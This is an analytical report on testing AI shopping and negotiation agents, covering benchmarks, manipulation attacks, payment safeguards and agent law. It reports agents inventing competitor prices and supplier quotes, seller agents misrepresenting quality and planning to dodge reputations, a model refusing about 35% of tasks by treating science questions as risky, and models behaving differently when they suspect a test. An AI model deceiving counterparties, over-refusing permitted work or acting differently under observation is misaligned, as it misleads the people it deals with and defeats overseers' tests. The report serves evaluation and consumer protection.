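For the bicycle, a price of $95 scores 5/40, or 0.125. A price of $80 scores 0.5, and only $60 scores 1. A score of 1 means the seller gained nothing, so 0.5 is a respectable result against an equally skilled opponent.

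A second measure, due diligence, is meant to separate skill from luck. It compares each of the agent's decisions with what a fixed "reasonable agent" procedure would have done at that point. The procedure gathers information before acting, opens with a position that favors the user, and concedes only after trying every better option. The score is the share of the agent's decisions that match the procedure's.

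Microsoft had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each negotiate against Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten rounds. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but in the buying task all four models paid close to the most their users were willing to pay.

Judging by their diligence scores, the models seem to have failed for different reasons. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of purchases, which Microsoft classifies as negligent. The other three models followed a reasonable procedure in roughly 90% of purchases and still got a poor price. Due diligence is therefore a weak guarantee for the user, and the procedure may not describe good bargaining, since following it helped so little.

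The models did better at scheduling. Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 90% of these tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 63%. Microsoft also reports that scheduling outcomes fell below the midpoint on average, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 90% unless the two results come from different prompts.

One such prompt told the agents to consult all available sources and push for the best outcome for the user. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in buying. For the bicycle, a gain of 0.12 would lower the price by $4.80. The instruction had little effect on GPT-4.1.

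In another test, the counterparties tried to manipulate the agents or extract private information. Models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to negotiate meetings with them, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got substantially worse outcomes. The models refused more often when buying. When they did negotiate a purchase, they scored about as low as they had against an honest seller. This doesn't show that they resisted manipulation, because their scores were already almost as low as possible.

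### Why the same model can score near 0 or 0.8

Three months later, a Microsoft team with some of the same members adapted both settings in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team used them to test several GPT models and to train Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. The scores use the same scale, and no deal scores zero.

| Model | Buying | Scheduling |
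|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.174 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the task | 0.838 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.804 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.767 | 0.573 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.727 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.702 |

GPT-4.1 had scored close to zero as a buyer in May. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference in its scores must come from the tests, for example from how stubborn the sellers were. The May result therefore doesn't show that agents always give the seller nearly everything. In the new test, GPT-5.5 bargained much better than the older models.

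The untrained Qwen model bargained badly because it stated its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages and its first offer averaged 95.6% of that limit, which would be about $96 for the bicycle. Training almost eliminated the disclosures and lowered the average first offer to 36.1% of the limit, or about $36, which left the model room to raise its offer.

Another exercise, based on real Craigslist listings, shows the change in a single negotiation. The seller asked $275, and the buyer's private target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, raised its offer to $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

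Training also taught the model to bluff. It supported its offers with prices of comparable items, some of which it had made up, since the exercise gave it no such information. Hua and colleagues rewarded the model only for the final outcome, which gave it no reason to avoid false claims that worked. Carson's defense of hardened negotiators covers misstatements about one's own limits, but an invented market price is a claim about the world that the seller may rely on. A user might also be liable for what the agent says, or not want to cheat the seller.

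Bargaining harder can also hurt the user. After training on the scheduling task, the model arranged meetings in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a version trained only on buying. It got the user's favorite slot more often (38% against 16%), but someone who needs the meeting may prefer a bad slot to no meeting.

Delay can also reduce the gains from a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), simulated supply-chain buyers and sellers with private information closed 98% to 99% of their deals but took about three rounds, compared with 1 to 1.5 for perfectly rational bargainers. The agents achieved about 95% of the possible gains when losses from delay were ignored, but about 66% when the market model included them.

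### Absurd arguments that work

A seller's agent can also try to talk the buyer's agent into a deal that is worse than walking away. The negotiation test in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that current models resist obvious attempts to exploit a contract, but it did not establish how they handle attackers who adapt. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) looked for arguments that human testers would not think of.

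Researchers had a model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turn each into about 12 bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in total. One tactic, based on an article about neural networks, has the buyer claim that a mathematical property of its payment software prevents it from paying more than $3. In others, the buyer cites an invented international treaty on coffee prices or compares the seller's situation to being stranded by rising seas.

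The researchers tried these tactics in a tiny coffee market. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4, so it starts with $40 worth of beans. The buyer has $30 in cash and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to make offers, accept one or walk away. At $5 a bean, the buyer can afford six. The seller then has $46 ($30 in cash and four beans worth $16) and the buyer has beans worth $48, so both gain.

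If the seller instead accepts $3 a bean and sells all ten, it ends with $30 rather than $40, and the buyer gets beans worth $80 for $30. Huang and colleagues counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4 a bean.

When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, neither side took a loss in 1,000 rounds. When the GPT-5 buyer used the tactics, a Gemini 2.5 Flash seller lost money in 0.2% of rounds, a GPT-5 seller in 0.5% and a Qwen3-4B seller in 17.1%. (According to a note in the article, "GPT-5" was GPT-5.1.) Zero losses in 1,000 rounds is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the tactics probably made GPT-5 slightly more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues give no baseline for Qwen3-4B, which may lose money even against a buyer that doesn't use the tactics.

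The agent under test acts for a seller, so these rates apply most directly to users who ask an agent to sell something, such as a car. A buyer's agent would take the equivalent loss if it paid more than $8 a bean, and it might do so at a higher or lower rate.

The low rates for GPT-5 and Gemini understate the risk in two ways. A seller that could have got $7 but accepts $4.10 because of an absurd story doesn't count as having lost anything. The rates also average over thousands of tactics, and a real attacker would reuse the ones that work.

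Huang and colleagues suspect that these tactics work because developers train and test models against manipulation that fools people, and tactics like the coffee treaty would fool hardly anyone. They have not tested this explanation, but they cite a case outside the laboratory in which Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks for a supposed company event and to accept deals at a loss. The reporters also showed the agent fabricated official documents, which a human shopkeeper who doubted them could have telephoned someone to check.

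### Sellers that lie about quality

In most purchases, unlike the coffee example, the seller knows more about the product than the buyer does. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market for studying how seller agents use this advantage and whether market rules can restrain them. In each simulation, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds.

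A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes these prices. Sellers choose what to make and what to advertise, and buyers learn the true quality only after paying.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
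| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 | $3 |

The last row applies only to the second of two versions of the market. In the first, buyers give each seller a thumbs up or down, and nothing else discourages lying. In the second, a seller can also attach a warrant to a product by staking money on its claim, $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer can challenge the claim for $1 and receives the seller's stake if the claim was false.

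If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying about a warranted product earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so lying is less profitable once p exceeds one quarter. A buyer has reason to challenge a claim when the chance that it is false exceeds one in eight, because the expected payout is then more than the $1 fee.

With ratings alone, sellers passed off low-quality products as high-quality ones in an average of 45.8 sales per simulation, or about 13% of all sales. With warrants available, this fell to 14.0 sales, or about 3%. Buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625. Honest sellers benefit from a rule that makes their claims credible, so a platform might introduce such a rule without driving them away.

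Lei and colleagues describe the lying as autonomous, but the instructions made profit the sellers' only objective and allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of the truth. Given this permission, 13% is surprisingly low. A seller has $18 to spend on production each round, enough for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Lying about all nine would earn $54, while selling the four honestly would earn $16. The instructions apparently didn't remove all of GPT-4o's tendency to avoid deception.

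Ratings also had little chance to work in the simulation. The buyers had far more money than they needed to buy everything for sale, and they bought it all, including products from sellers with bad ratings. Sellers therefore lost no sales because of a bad reputation. Warrants reduced lying in this market, but the results can't show how warrants compare with a rating system that buyers take seriously.

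Ratings have known weaknesses even when buyers pay attention to them. When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every seller showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when ratings no longer matter. On average, 63.4% showed an intention to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. Real sellers can do both by closing one account and opening another.

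Warrants worked less well when messages told the sellers that they were in a price war: sellers made an average of 8.0 deceptive sales with warrants and 9.8 without. When the pressure came from higher platform fees, the average was between 7 and 10 without warrants and zero with them. Oddly, all these averages are far below the 45.8 in the original market, which had no such pressure. Sellers could talk to each other only in the pressure tests, so the conversations may have changed their behavior as much as the pressure did.

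A warrant also works only if someone can check the claim. In the simulation, this is always possible because each product is set to either high or low quality. A claim that a hotel room has a bathtub would be nearly as easy to settle, but a claim that the room is quiet could lead to a dispute that costs more than $1.

### Refusing at first and giving in later

Someone who can keep talking can try again if the first attempt fails. In *CONSCIENTIA* (April 2026), Sinha, Das and colleagues studied persistence in a simplified simulation of New York City. In the simulation, 150 "Blue" agents try to reach a destination, while 100 "Red" agents earn advertising revenue by talking them into routes past billboards. All the agents run on Qwen3-4B, and a Blue agent can't see whether the stranger offering directions is Blue or Red.

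After each simulation, the researchers retrained the agents on examples of desirable and undesirable behavior, and they repeated this ten times. The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. In the best generation for billboard visits, which was not the one with the most arrivals, 70.7% of Blue agents visited a billboard location. The Red agents were also trained, so the Blue agents' opponents were adapting too.

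In every generation, the Blue agents initially rejected more than 90% of suggestions to go straight to a billboard. But in an analysis of 1,500 journeys, 84.6% of the agents that first refused a malicious suggestion fell for the manipulation later. Agents that met a Red agent once ended up at a billboard 56.6% of the time, compared with 94.8% for those with several encounters. A test that records only an agent's first answer would miss most of these failures.

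The most common problem was confusion after conflicting advice. An agent that had planned a route often lost track of its plan after receiving several contradictory suggestions. A shopping agent could similarly refuse an extended warranty three times and then, after a long discussion of delivery dates and discounts, accept a bundle that includes it.

The percentages probably overstate what the Red agents achieved by talking. Every billboard visit counts against a Blue agent, even if no Red agent led it there, and a small model that reaches its destination only half of the time wanders a lot. An agent that wanders for longer also meets more Red agents and passes more billboards, so repeated encounters and billboard visits would be correlated even if the Blue agents ignored the advice. To isolate the effect of persistence, the researchers would have to assign the number of encounters at random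 and compare agents that had traveled equally far.

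## What tests in simulated shops can show

Researchers have run most experiments on purchasing agents in shops and markets they built themselves, where they decide what the agent reads and what counts as a good purchase. This control lets them find out what causes an agent to choose badly, but it is much harder to learn from these experiments how often real users lose money.

### The parts of a sound test

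*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a small experiment on sponsored products, has most of the parts a simulated-shop test needs. An assistant asks a simulated shopper about their preferences, and a language model then picks a product. The researchers know which product suits the shopper best in each of 40 cases, so they can check whether the model picked it. They ran each case in three versions. The neutral version is the control. The "soft" version mentions that the platform has an interest in the sponsored product. In the "targeted" version, the assistant asks a one-sided question that favors that product, as if a laptop seller asked about weight but never about battery life.

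The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 cases, and with neutral questions the model chose it in exactly those 16. Mentioning the platform's interest did not change its choices. The one-sided questions raised the number to 28, and all 12 additional choices left the shopper worse off. In all three versions, every product the model chose was within the shopper's budget. A test that checked only the budget would have missed this harm, so researchers need to measure harm separately from task success.

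The experiment's main weakness is that its repeat test was not independent. A second model made the same choices in all 120 trials, but it received the same questions about the same products.

Without a control condition, ordinary mistakes can look like the effect of manipulation. Wadi and Ma tested eight models in a mock shop where no seller tried to trick them. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that the agents chose the lowest unit price less often when the request was vague and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost.

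Choice rates can also hide how much a manipulation costs. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products and added one sentence to one product's description, such as a claim that experts recommend it. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence looked equally strong at equal prices, since with each one the models chose the product at least 95% of the time. But the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

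Buecheler and colleagues also swapped the order of the products and switched which one carried the sentence. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first option could appear swayed by the sentence or unaffected by it, depending on where the researchers put it.

### Built, copied, live and text-only shops

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built site | Moderate, since pages are simpler than real ones | High | High to build, low per trial |
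| Saved copy of a real site | Real design, but some functions may not work | High | Moderate |
| Live site | Highest | Low | High, with constant upkeep |
| Text-only choice | Low, since the agent doesn't browse | High | Very low |

Text-only choices take little enough compute that Buecheler and colleagues could run 113,472 trials. But tests in which a model only reads two product descriptions can't show whether it would get stuck on a checkout page or overlook a pre-ticked box.

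Layouts, stock and access rules on live sites may change without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a few months later, according to *ShopGym* (2026). *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that these changes make it hard for software to verify that an agent succeeded. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that an agent can fail on a live site through its own error or because the site blocked it or left out information it needed. For SusBench, which adds dark patterns to live pages, Guo and colleagues dropped sites that kept agents out by testing whether visitors were human. Some tasks also failed because a coffee shop was closed when the agent tried to order at night.

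Some methods combine the realism of live shops with the control of simulated ones. SusBench keeps the real site but controls the dark pattern. Each design took about 30 minutes of work, or roughly 60 hours for all 123. ShopGym's software explores a real shop, records its categories, navigation and functions, and builds an anonymous imitation that researchers can freeze. Some attacks cannot acceptably be tested on live sites. For example, publishing a false health warning to test agents would also mislead people.

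### How many trials are enough

An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 trials may still have a true failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 independent trials without a failure is 0.97 to the power of 100, which is just under the usual 5% threshold for ruling a rate out. The rule of three approximates the highest failure rate still plausible after a run with no failures by dividing 3 by the number of trials. It therefore takes about 600 trials without a failure to rule out rates above 0.5%, and about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1%.

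When buyers used absurd arguments, GPT-5 sold coffee beans at a loss 0.5% of the time. At that rate, a million deals under the same conditions would include 5,000 sales at a loss, but a 100-trial test would have a 61% chance of finding none.

Comparing two conditions takes more trials. If an agent buys an inferior product 5% of the time in the control condition and 10% of the time with the manipulation, researchers need about 430 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

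These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeating one task a thousand times reveals little about other tasks. Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials per condition but used only six pairs of products in each category, so they warn that their margins of error may be too narrow.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Visa had 22 agents shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance in November 2026, and that they succeeded about 57% of the time. Agents from Google and Meta led with 82%, a Claude agent came third with 76%, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64%. These percentages are consistent with 45 trials per agent, 15 for each product. With so few trials, chance could easily explain the gap between first and third place, and just possibly the gap between first and sixth.

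### From a test score to harm in the world

A high failure rate in a test implies a similar rate of harm to users only if four premises hold:

1. Someone uses the manipulation in practice.
2. Agents meet it while shopping for people.
3. The tested model and its software resemble those in use.
4. The user doesn't catch the error in time.

The harm a trick causes depends on how often agents fall for it, how often it appears in real purchases, and how often users miss the resulting errors. Suppose agents fall for a trick 40% of the time in a test, but only 1% of real purchases involve it and users catch a quarter of the errors. A million purchases would then produce 3,000 uncaught errors. Applying the test rate to every purchase would give an estimate of 400,000.

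Researchers invent many of the attacks they test, and perhaps nobody else will ever use them. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed the Magentic Marketplace study as neither an incident nor a hazard, because the events were simulated and no harm had occurred (*Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities*, 2025).

This objection is weak for dark patterns, which regulators have found to be common on real sites, but stronger for hidden instructions. Google searched a public archive of billions of web pages for them and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, though malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The archive leaves out pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers. The search also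 produced a large number of false alarms, many from research papers about prompt injection.

A common trick does no harm if agents never encounter it, and Amazon, for one, keeps other companies' agents out. Visa's Forestell (2026) says 72% of US consumers have used an AI assistant to discover products, but that letting one buy is more complicated. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) describes fake shops that used the name of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley and offered discounts of up to 80%. This is some field evidence that assistants can lead people to fraudulent shops, but it doesn't show that an agent has paid one.

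The same model can behave differently in different software. In SusBench, Claude Sonnet 4 was better at avoiding pop-up advertisements in BrowserUse than in Anthropic's own software, but worse at avoiding advertisements disguised as buttons. The overall avoidance rates were similar (66% and 62%), so they don't show these differences.

Testers may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a general test of agents in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It classed science questions as risky, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The replies didn't mention the switch, which appeared only in a separate log. Shopping requests are unlikely to trigger such a filter, but testers of any agent should check the logs.

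Many tests have no user to check what the agent does, so they can overstate harm. When OpenAI's agent asked for permission in SusBench, for example, a small model automatically answered "yes", but a careful user might have refused.

The best field evidence suggests that users don't notice moderate losses. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025. They struck 186 deals, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. The company also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, for items with a median price of $12.

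Participants rated the deals almost equally fair for both models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, but chance could easily produce that split. They had also seen the results of all four markets, which ordinary users never see. However, nobody was trying to manipulate the agents, and people might well notice a $400 loss.

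*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar weakness among 36 participants supervising a programming agent. They were often highly confident while missing errors that produced no visible failure. A user who receives the right kettle at an inflated price may likewise see no sign that anything went wrong.

The evidence supports the inference best for pre-ticked extras, which are common at ordinary checkouts and fool several kinds of agent, and least for the invented-substance attack, which researchers have shown only in an experiment.

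### Judges that miss errors

Ordinary code can check what is in a cart, but researchers often use a language model to judge whether an agent was honest or careful. These judges can agree well with people. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the judge's final verdict matched the researchers' own in 43 of 50 cases. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, reports about 90% agreement between GPT-5.6 Terra and human judges on individual scoring items. The model and the humans each passed 29 of 245 attempts, but only 22 attempts passed with both. Their overall pass rates were therefore the same, even though the humans failed about a quarter of the attempts that the model passed.

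Agreement can also be high while a judge misses most of the serious errors, because errors are rare. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The model acting as judge had often recorded such problems, but its scoring form had no category for cart errors, so it put them under "brand voice." The check that could block a faulty agent also did not use the scores.

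In an earlier batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. If a judge catches failures at that rate, a test with no recorded failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 13%, rather than 3%.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. According to Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, SocialReasoning-Bench uses the tested model as its own judge unless the tester chooses another. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other biases in judging agents, including a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice wrong values in a tool call, which could lead a judge to approve a hotel booking for the wrong night.

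### Tests fitted to one agent, and agents that recognize tests

Testers often develop attacks by trying them on a model. Microsoft's *Generating data* describes an option to validate bargaining tricks against an assistant before using them in a test. If testers keep only the tricks that work on one model, that model will look weaker than it is relative to others, and the test will leave out tricks that work only on other models. Developing attacks on one set of models and testing a different set would avoid this.

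Tests can also understate harm if a model suspects a test and behaves better than it would in a real shop. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in 19% of single-turn trials with visible reasoning and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the trials in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that whole gap and occurred in 19% of trials, it would lower the measured rate of unsafe actions by about 3 percentage points. But models may recognize a test without mentioning it in their visible reasoning.

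It is also unclear whether models behave better because they suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, but it also cites an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks barely changed the answers of open-weight models. In one SayDo trial, a model noted that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

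An agent's reasoning is a poor guide to its shopping choices. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents often acknowledged a user's values in their reasoning but didn't consistently act on them, and tended to settle for choices that were quick and easy to justify. Testers therefore need to score what the agent bought separately from how it explained the purchase.

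### Which current models have faced these tests

Results can go out of date within months, and newer models don't always behave better. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and negotiates with suppliers. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 again used deceptive tactics that had largely disappeared with Opus 4.8, such as inventing a lower quote from a competing supplier. Claude Opus 5 later reached a record average balance of $11,182 and also made up supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

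TechFeed reports that Anthropic's own audit had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. The two results can both be correct, because a model may be honest in most situations and still bluff when its only goal is profit. The simulation also has a small sample. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports each score as an average of five runs, and a tactic that never appears in five runs could still occur in up to 45% of runs overall.

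| Tester | Newest models | Setting | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, November 2026 | Gemini 4, Meta's Muse, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI | Shopping for three products | None |
| Davidson and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 | Ranking of product listings | True denials with planted warnings |
| Li and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Nine mock marketplaces | Late fees, preselected extras, paid placement |
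| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Prompt injection tests | Hidden instructions |
| *ScamWorld*, 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 | Rebuilt scam sites | Fraud |
| Andon Labs, summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Simulated vending business | Dishonest suppliers |

Visa's test is the only one here that includes Gemini 4, and it measured whether agents could work out what a shopper wanted, not whether they could resist a dishonest seller. None of these tests covers Claude Fable 5.2, which SayDo tested only with robots. For models this new, the earlier experiments are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting failure rates. For instance, agents have continued to favor products with a shop's own badge from one generation of models to the next.

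## Approval, spending limits and liability

A planted warning, a pre-ticked box and a false claim in a negotiation mislead an agent in different ways, but they cost the user money only when the agent pays. Protections at the point of payment therefore limit the losses from every kind of manipulation, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. An agent can ask for approval, stay below a spending limit, buy only from approved sellers, and leave the user time to cancel. These protections don't make the agent choose better or stop it from giving away personal data.

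### One purchase through a payment protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets shops and payment companies check that a user allowed an agent's purchase. Google has since contributed it to a wider effort to set standards for agents, begun in April by the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for secure login. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The protocol therefore treats every language model in a transaction, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker and uses only ordinary software for the checks.

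The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Each starts as an "open" mandate that sets limits, and becomes "closed" when the agent applies it to one purchase.

The specification's example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199. If the user doesn't want to wait while the agent shops, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

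1. The user says what to buy. The agent drafts open mandates that name the shoe, one approved shop and a limit of $200, and that expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface," a screen that no language model controls, shows these limits to the user, confirms the user's identity (by fingerprint, for example) and signs the mandates. The user can now leave.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that states the item, the price, the shipping terms and a 30-day return policy.
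4. The agent closes both mandates with its own digital key. Each now contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart and the approved items, then requests payment.
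7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

| Protection | Harm it stops | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approval screen | The agent shows the user one purchase and authorizes another | The agent has already picked a poor product |
| Spending limit | A charge of $250 | A charge of $199 for shoes worth $120 |
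| Approved seller | Payment to a fake shop that the agent finds later | Payment to a fake shop that the user approved |
| Approved items | A second pair or a warranty in the cart | An inferior shoe that the user approved |
| Shop's signature | The shop later denies its price or return policy | False claims about the shoe |
| Agent's key and expiry time | A thief copies the mandate and uses it elsewhere | A hijacked agent buys something within the limits |

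The check on items is stricter than a spending limit. A mandate that lists only a plane ticket rules out pre-ticked insurance, even when the total is within budget. However, the shop does this check, and it may be the shop that pre-ticked the insurance. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, which covers the amount and the payee but not the cart's contents. A dishonest shop could therefore ignore the mismatch and charge for the insurance, although the signed documents would be evidence of this in a dispute.

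The agent also drafts the limits that the user approves. If the operator's system prompt favors one airline, the draft may list that airline as the only approved seller. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes one option in which the agent's provider runs the approval screen and signs the mandates itself. This protects the user from a hijacked model, but it doesn't stop an operator from favoring a seller that sponsors it.

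AP2's *Payment Mandate* also lets a user authorize repeated purchases, such as one a month for a year, with a cap on the total. That is more convenient, but a hijacked agent could waste the whole budget before the user noticed. The agent must not reuse a single-purchase mandate unless the shop or payment company has rejected the first attempt. The protocol allows payment companies to refuse duplicates but doesn't require them to.

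### What a signature proves

A signed mandate can prove that the user allowed a purchase, but not that it was a good one. AP2 claims only that the limits bound the damage when the agent chooses badly, which for the sneakers means a loss of at most $200. The limits have to be wider when the user can't name an exact product in advance. In one example from AP2's documentation, a user requests two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. An agent could pay $990 for poor seats and stay within that spending limit.

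When a shop is unsure whether an offer meets the user's conditions, it can ask the user to come back and confirm. This helps prevent honest mistakes, but a shop with poor seats to sell has little reason to ask.

The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence in a dispute. *AP2 Mandates*, from the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) documentation, says the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. A user who signed for a $900 flight will find it harder to argue that they never authorized it. To show that the agent chose badly, they would need a record of a $500 flight it passed over, which the mandates don't include.

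### Whether people notice a bad choice

Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes automation bias, which leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring, which makes them more likely to agree with a choice they see before forming their own view. An agent that presents a finished cart for approval makes both more likely.

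According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), companies that sell agents recognize the risk of approval fatigue. Perplexity and Anthropic both call it a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately or to disguise harmful actions with harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be saving their attention for when something looks wrong, which would help them catch a stalled checkout but not an inflated price on a normal-looking receipt.

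Evidence from other kinds of work supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that handle files and found that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do (some involved both). People mostly report failures, so these counts can't show how often a request for approval prevented one.

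In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed a long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who missed hidden defects had often made only generic checks or misread evidence of the defects. For a shopper, a generic check would be confirming that an order number arrived.

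None of these studies asked people to approve purchases. A cart is easier to read than code, so shoppers may be better at catching a wrong size or an unwanted warranty. But they are unlikely to notice a poor choice if the screen shows only the $900 flight, without the alternatives. Participants in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings likewise rated the weaker model's deals about as fair as the stronger one's.

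An approval screen would be more useful if it showed the cheapest alternative that met the request and any payment behind the recommendation. It should also appear rarely. Suppose that each year a user makes 100 purchases of $20 and five much larger ones through an agent, and approves only the large ones. The small purchases put at most $2,000 a year at risk. An agent that overpaid by 10% on all of them would cost the user about $180 a year without asking for approval.

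### Cancellation and refunds

A right to cancel helps users who discover a mistake after paying. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The exceptions include plane tickets and hotel rooms for fixed dates, which people often ask agents to book. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so returns usually depend on the seller's policy.

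Under AP2, the shop's signed checkout can record its refund policy. But the protocol's existing checkout limits cover only sellers and items, so a user who wants a refundable ticket can't yet have software enforce that condition. Developers can define new kinds of limits, and refund terms would be a sensible addition. The user would still have to notice the problem before the deadline to get a refund.

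### The duties of a human agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, sets out what such an agent owes. Three of the duties matter most for shopping:

- **Care:** the agent must work with the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances.
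- **Loyalty:** the agent must act for the principal's benefit, and may not take payments from the other side or represent it without the principal's consent.
- **Confidentiality:** the agent may not use or reveal the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or anyone else's.

A human agent who bought the first toaster they found without comparing prices would probably breach the duty of care. An agent who steered the principal to a $900 flight in return for a secret commission would breach the duty of loyalty, and one who told a bicycle seller that the principal would pay up to $100 would breach the duty of confidentiality.

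### Whether operators should owe the same duties

An argument for extending these duties to software agents could run as follows:

1. A person who buys things for someone else owes them care, loyalty and confidentiality, because the other person depends on them and can't easily check their work.
2. A purchasing agent does the same work, and its user depends on it in the same way.
3. If two services create the same dependence, the same duties should apply to both.
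4. Therefore purchasing agents, or the companies that operate them, should owe their users these duties.

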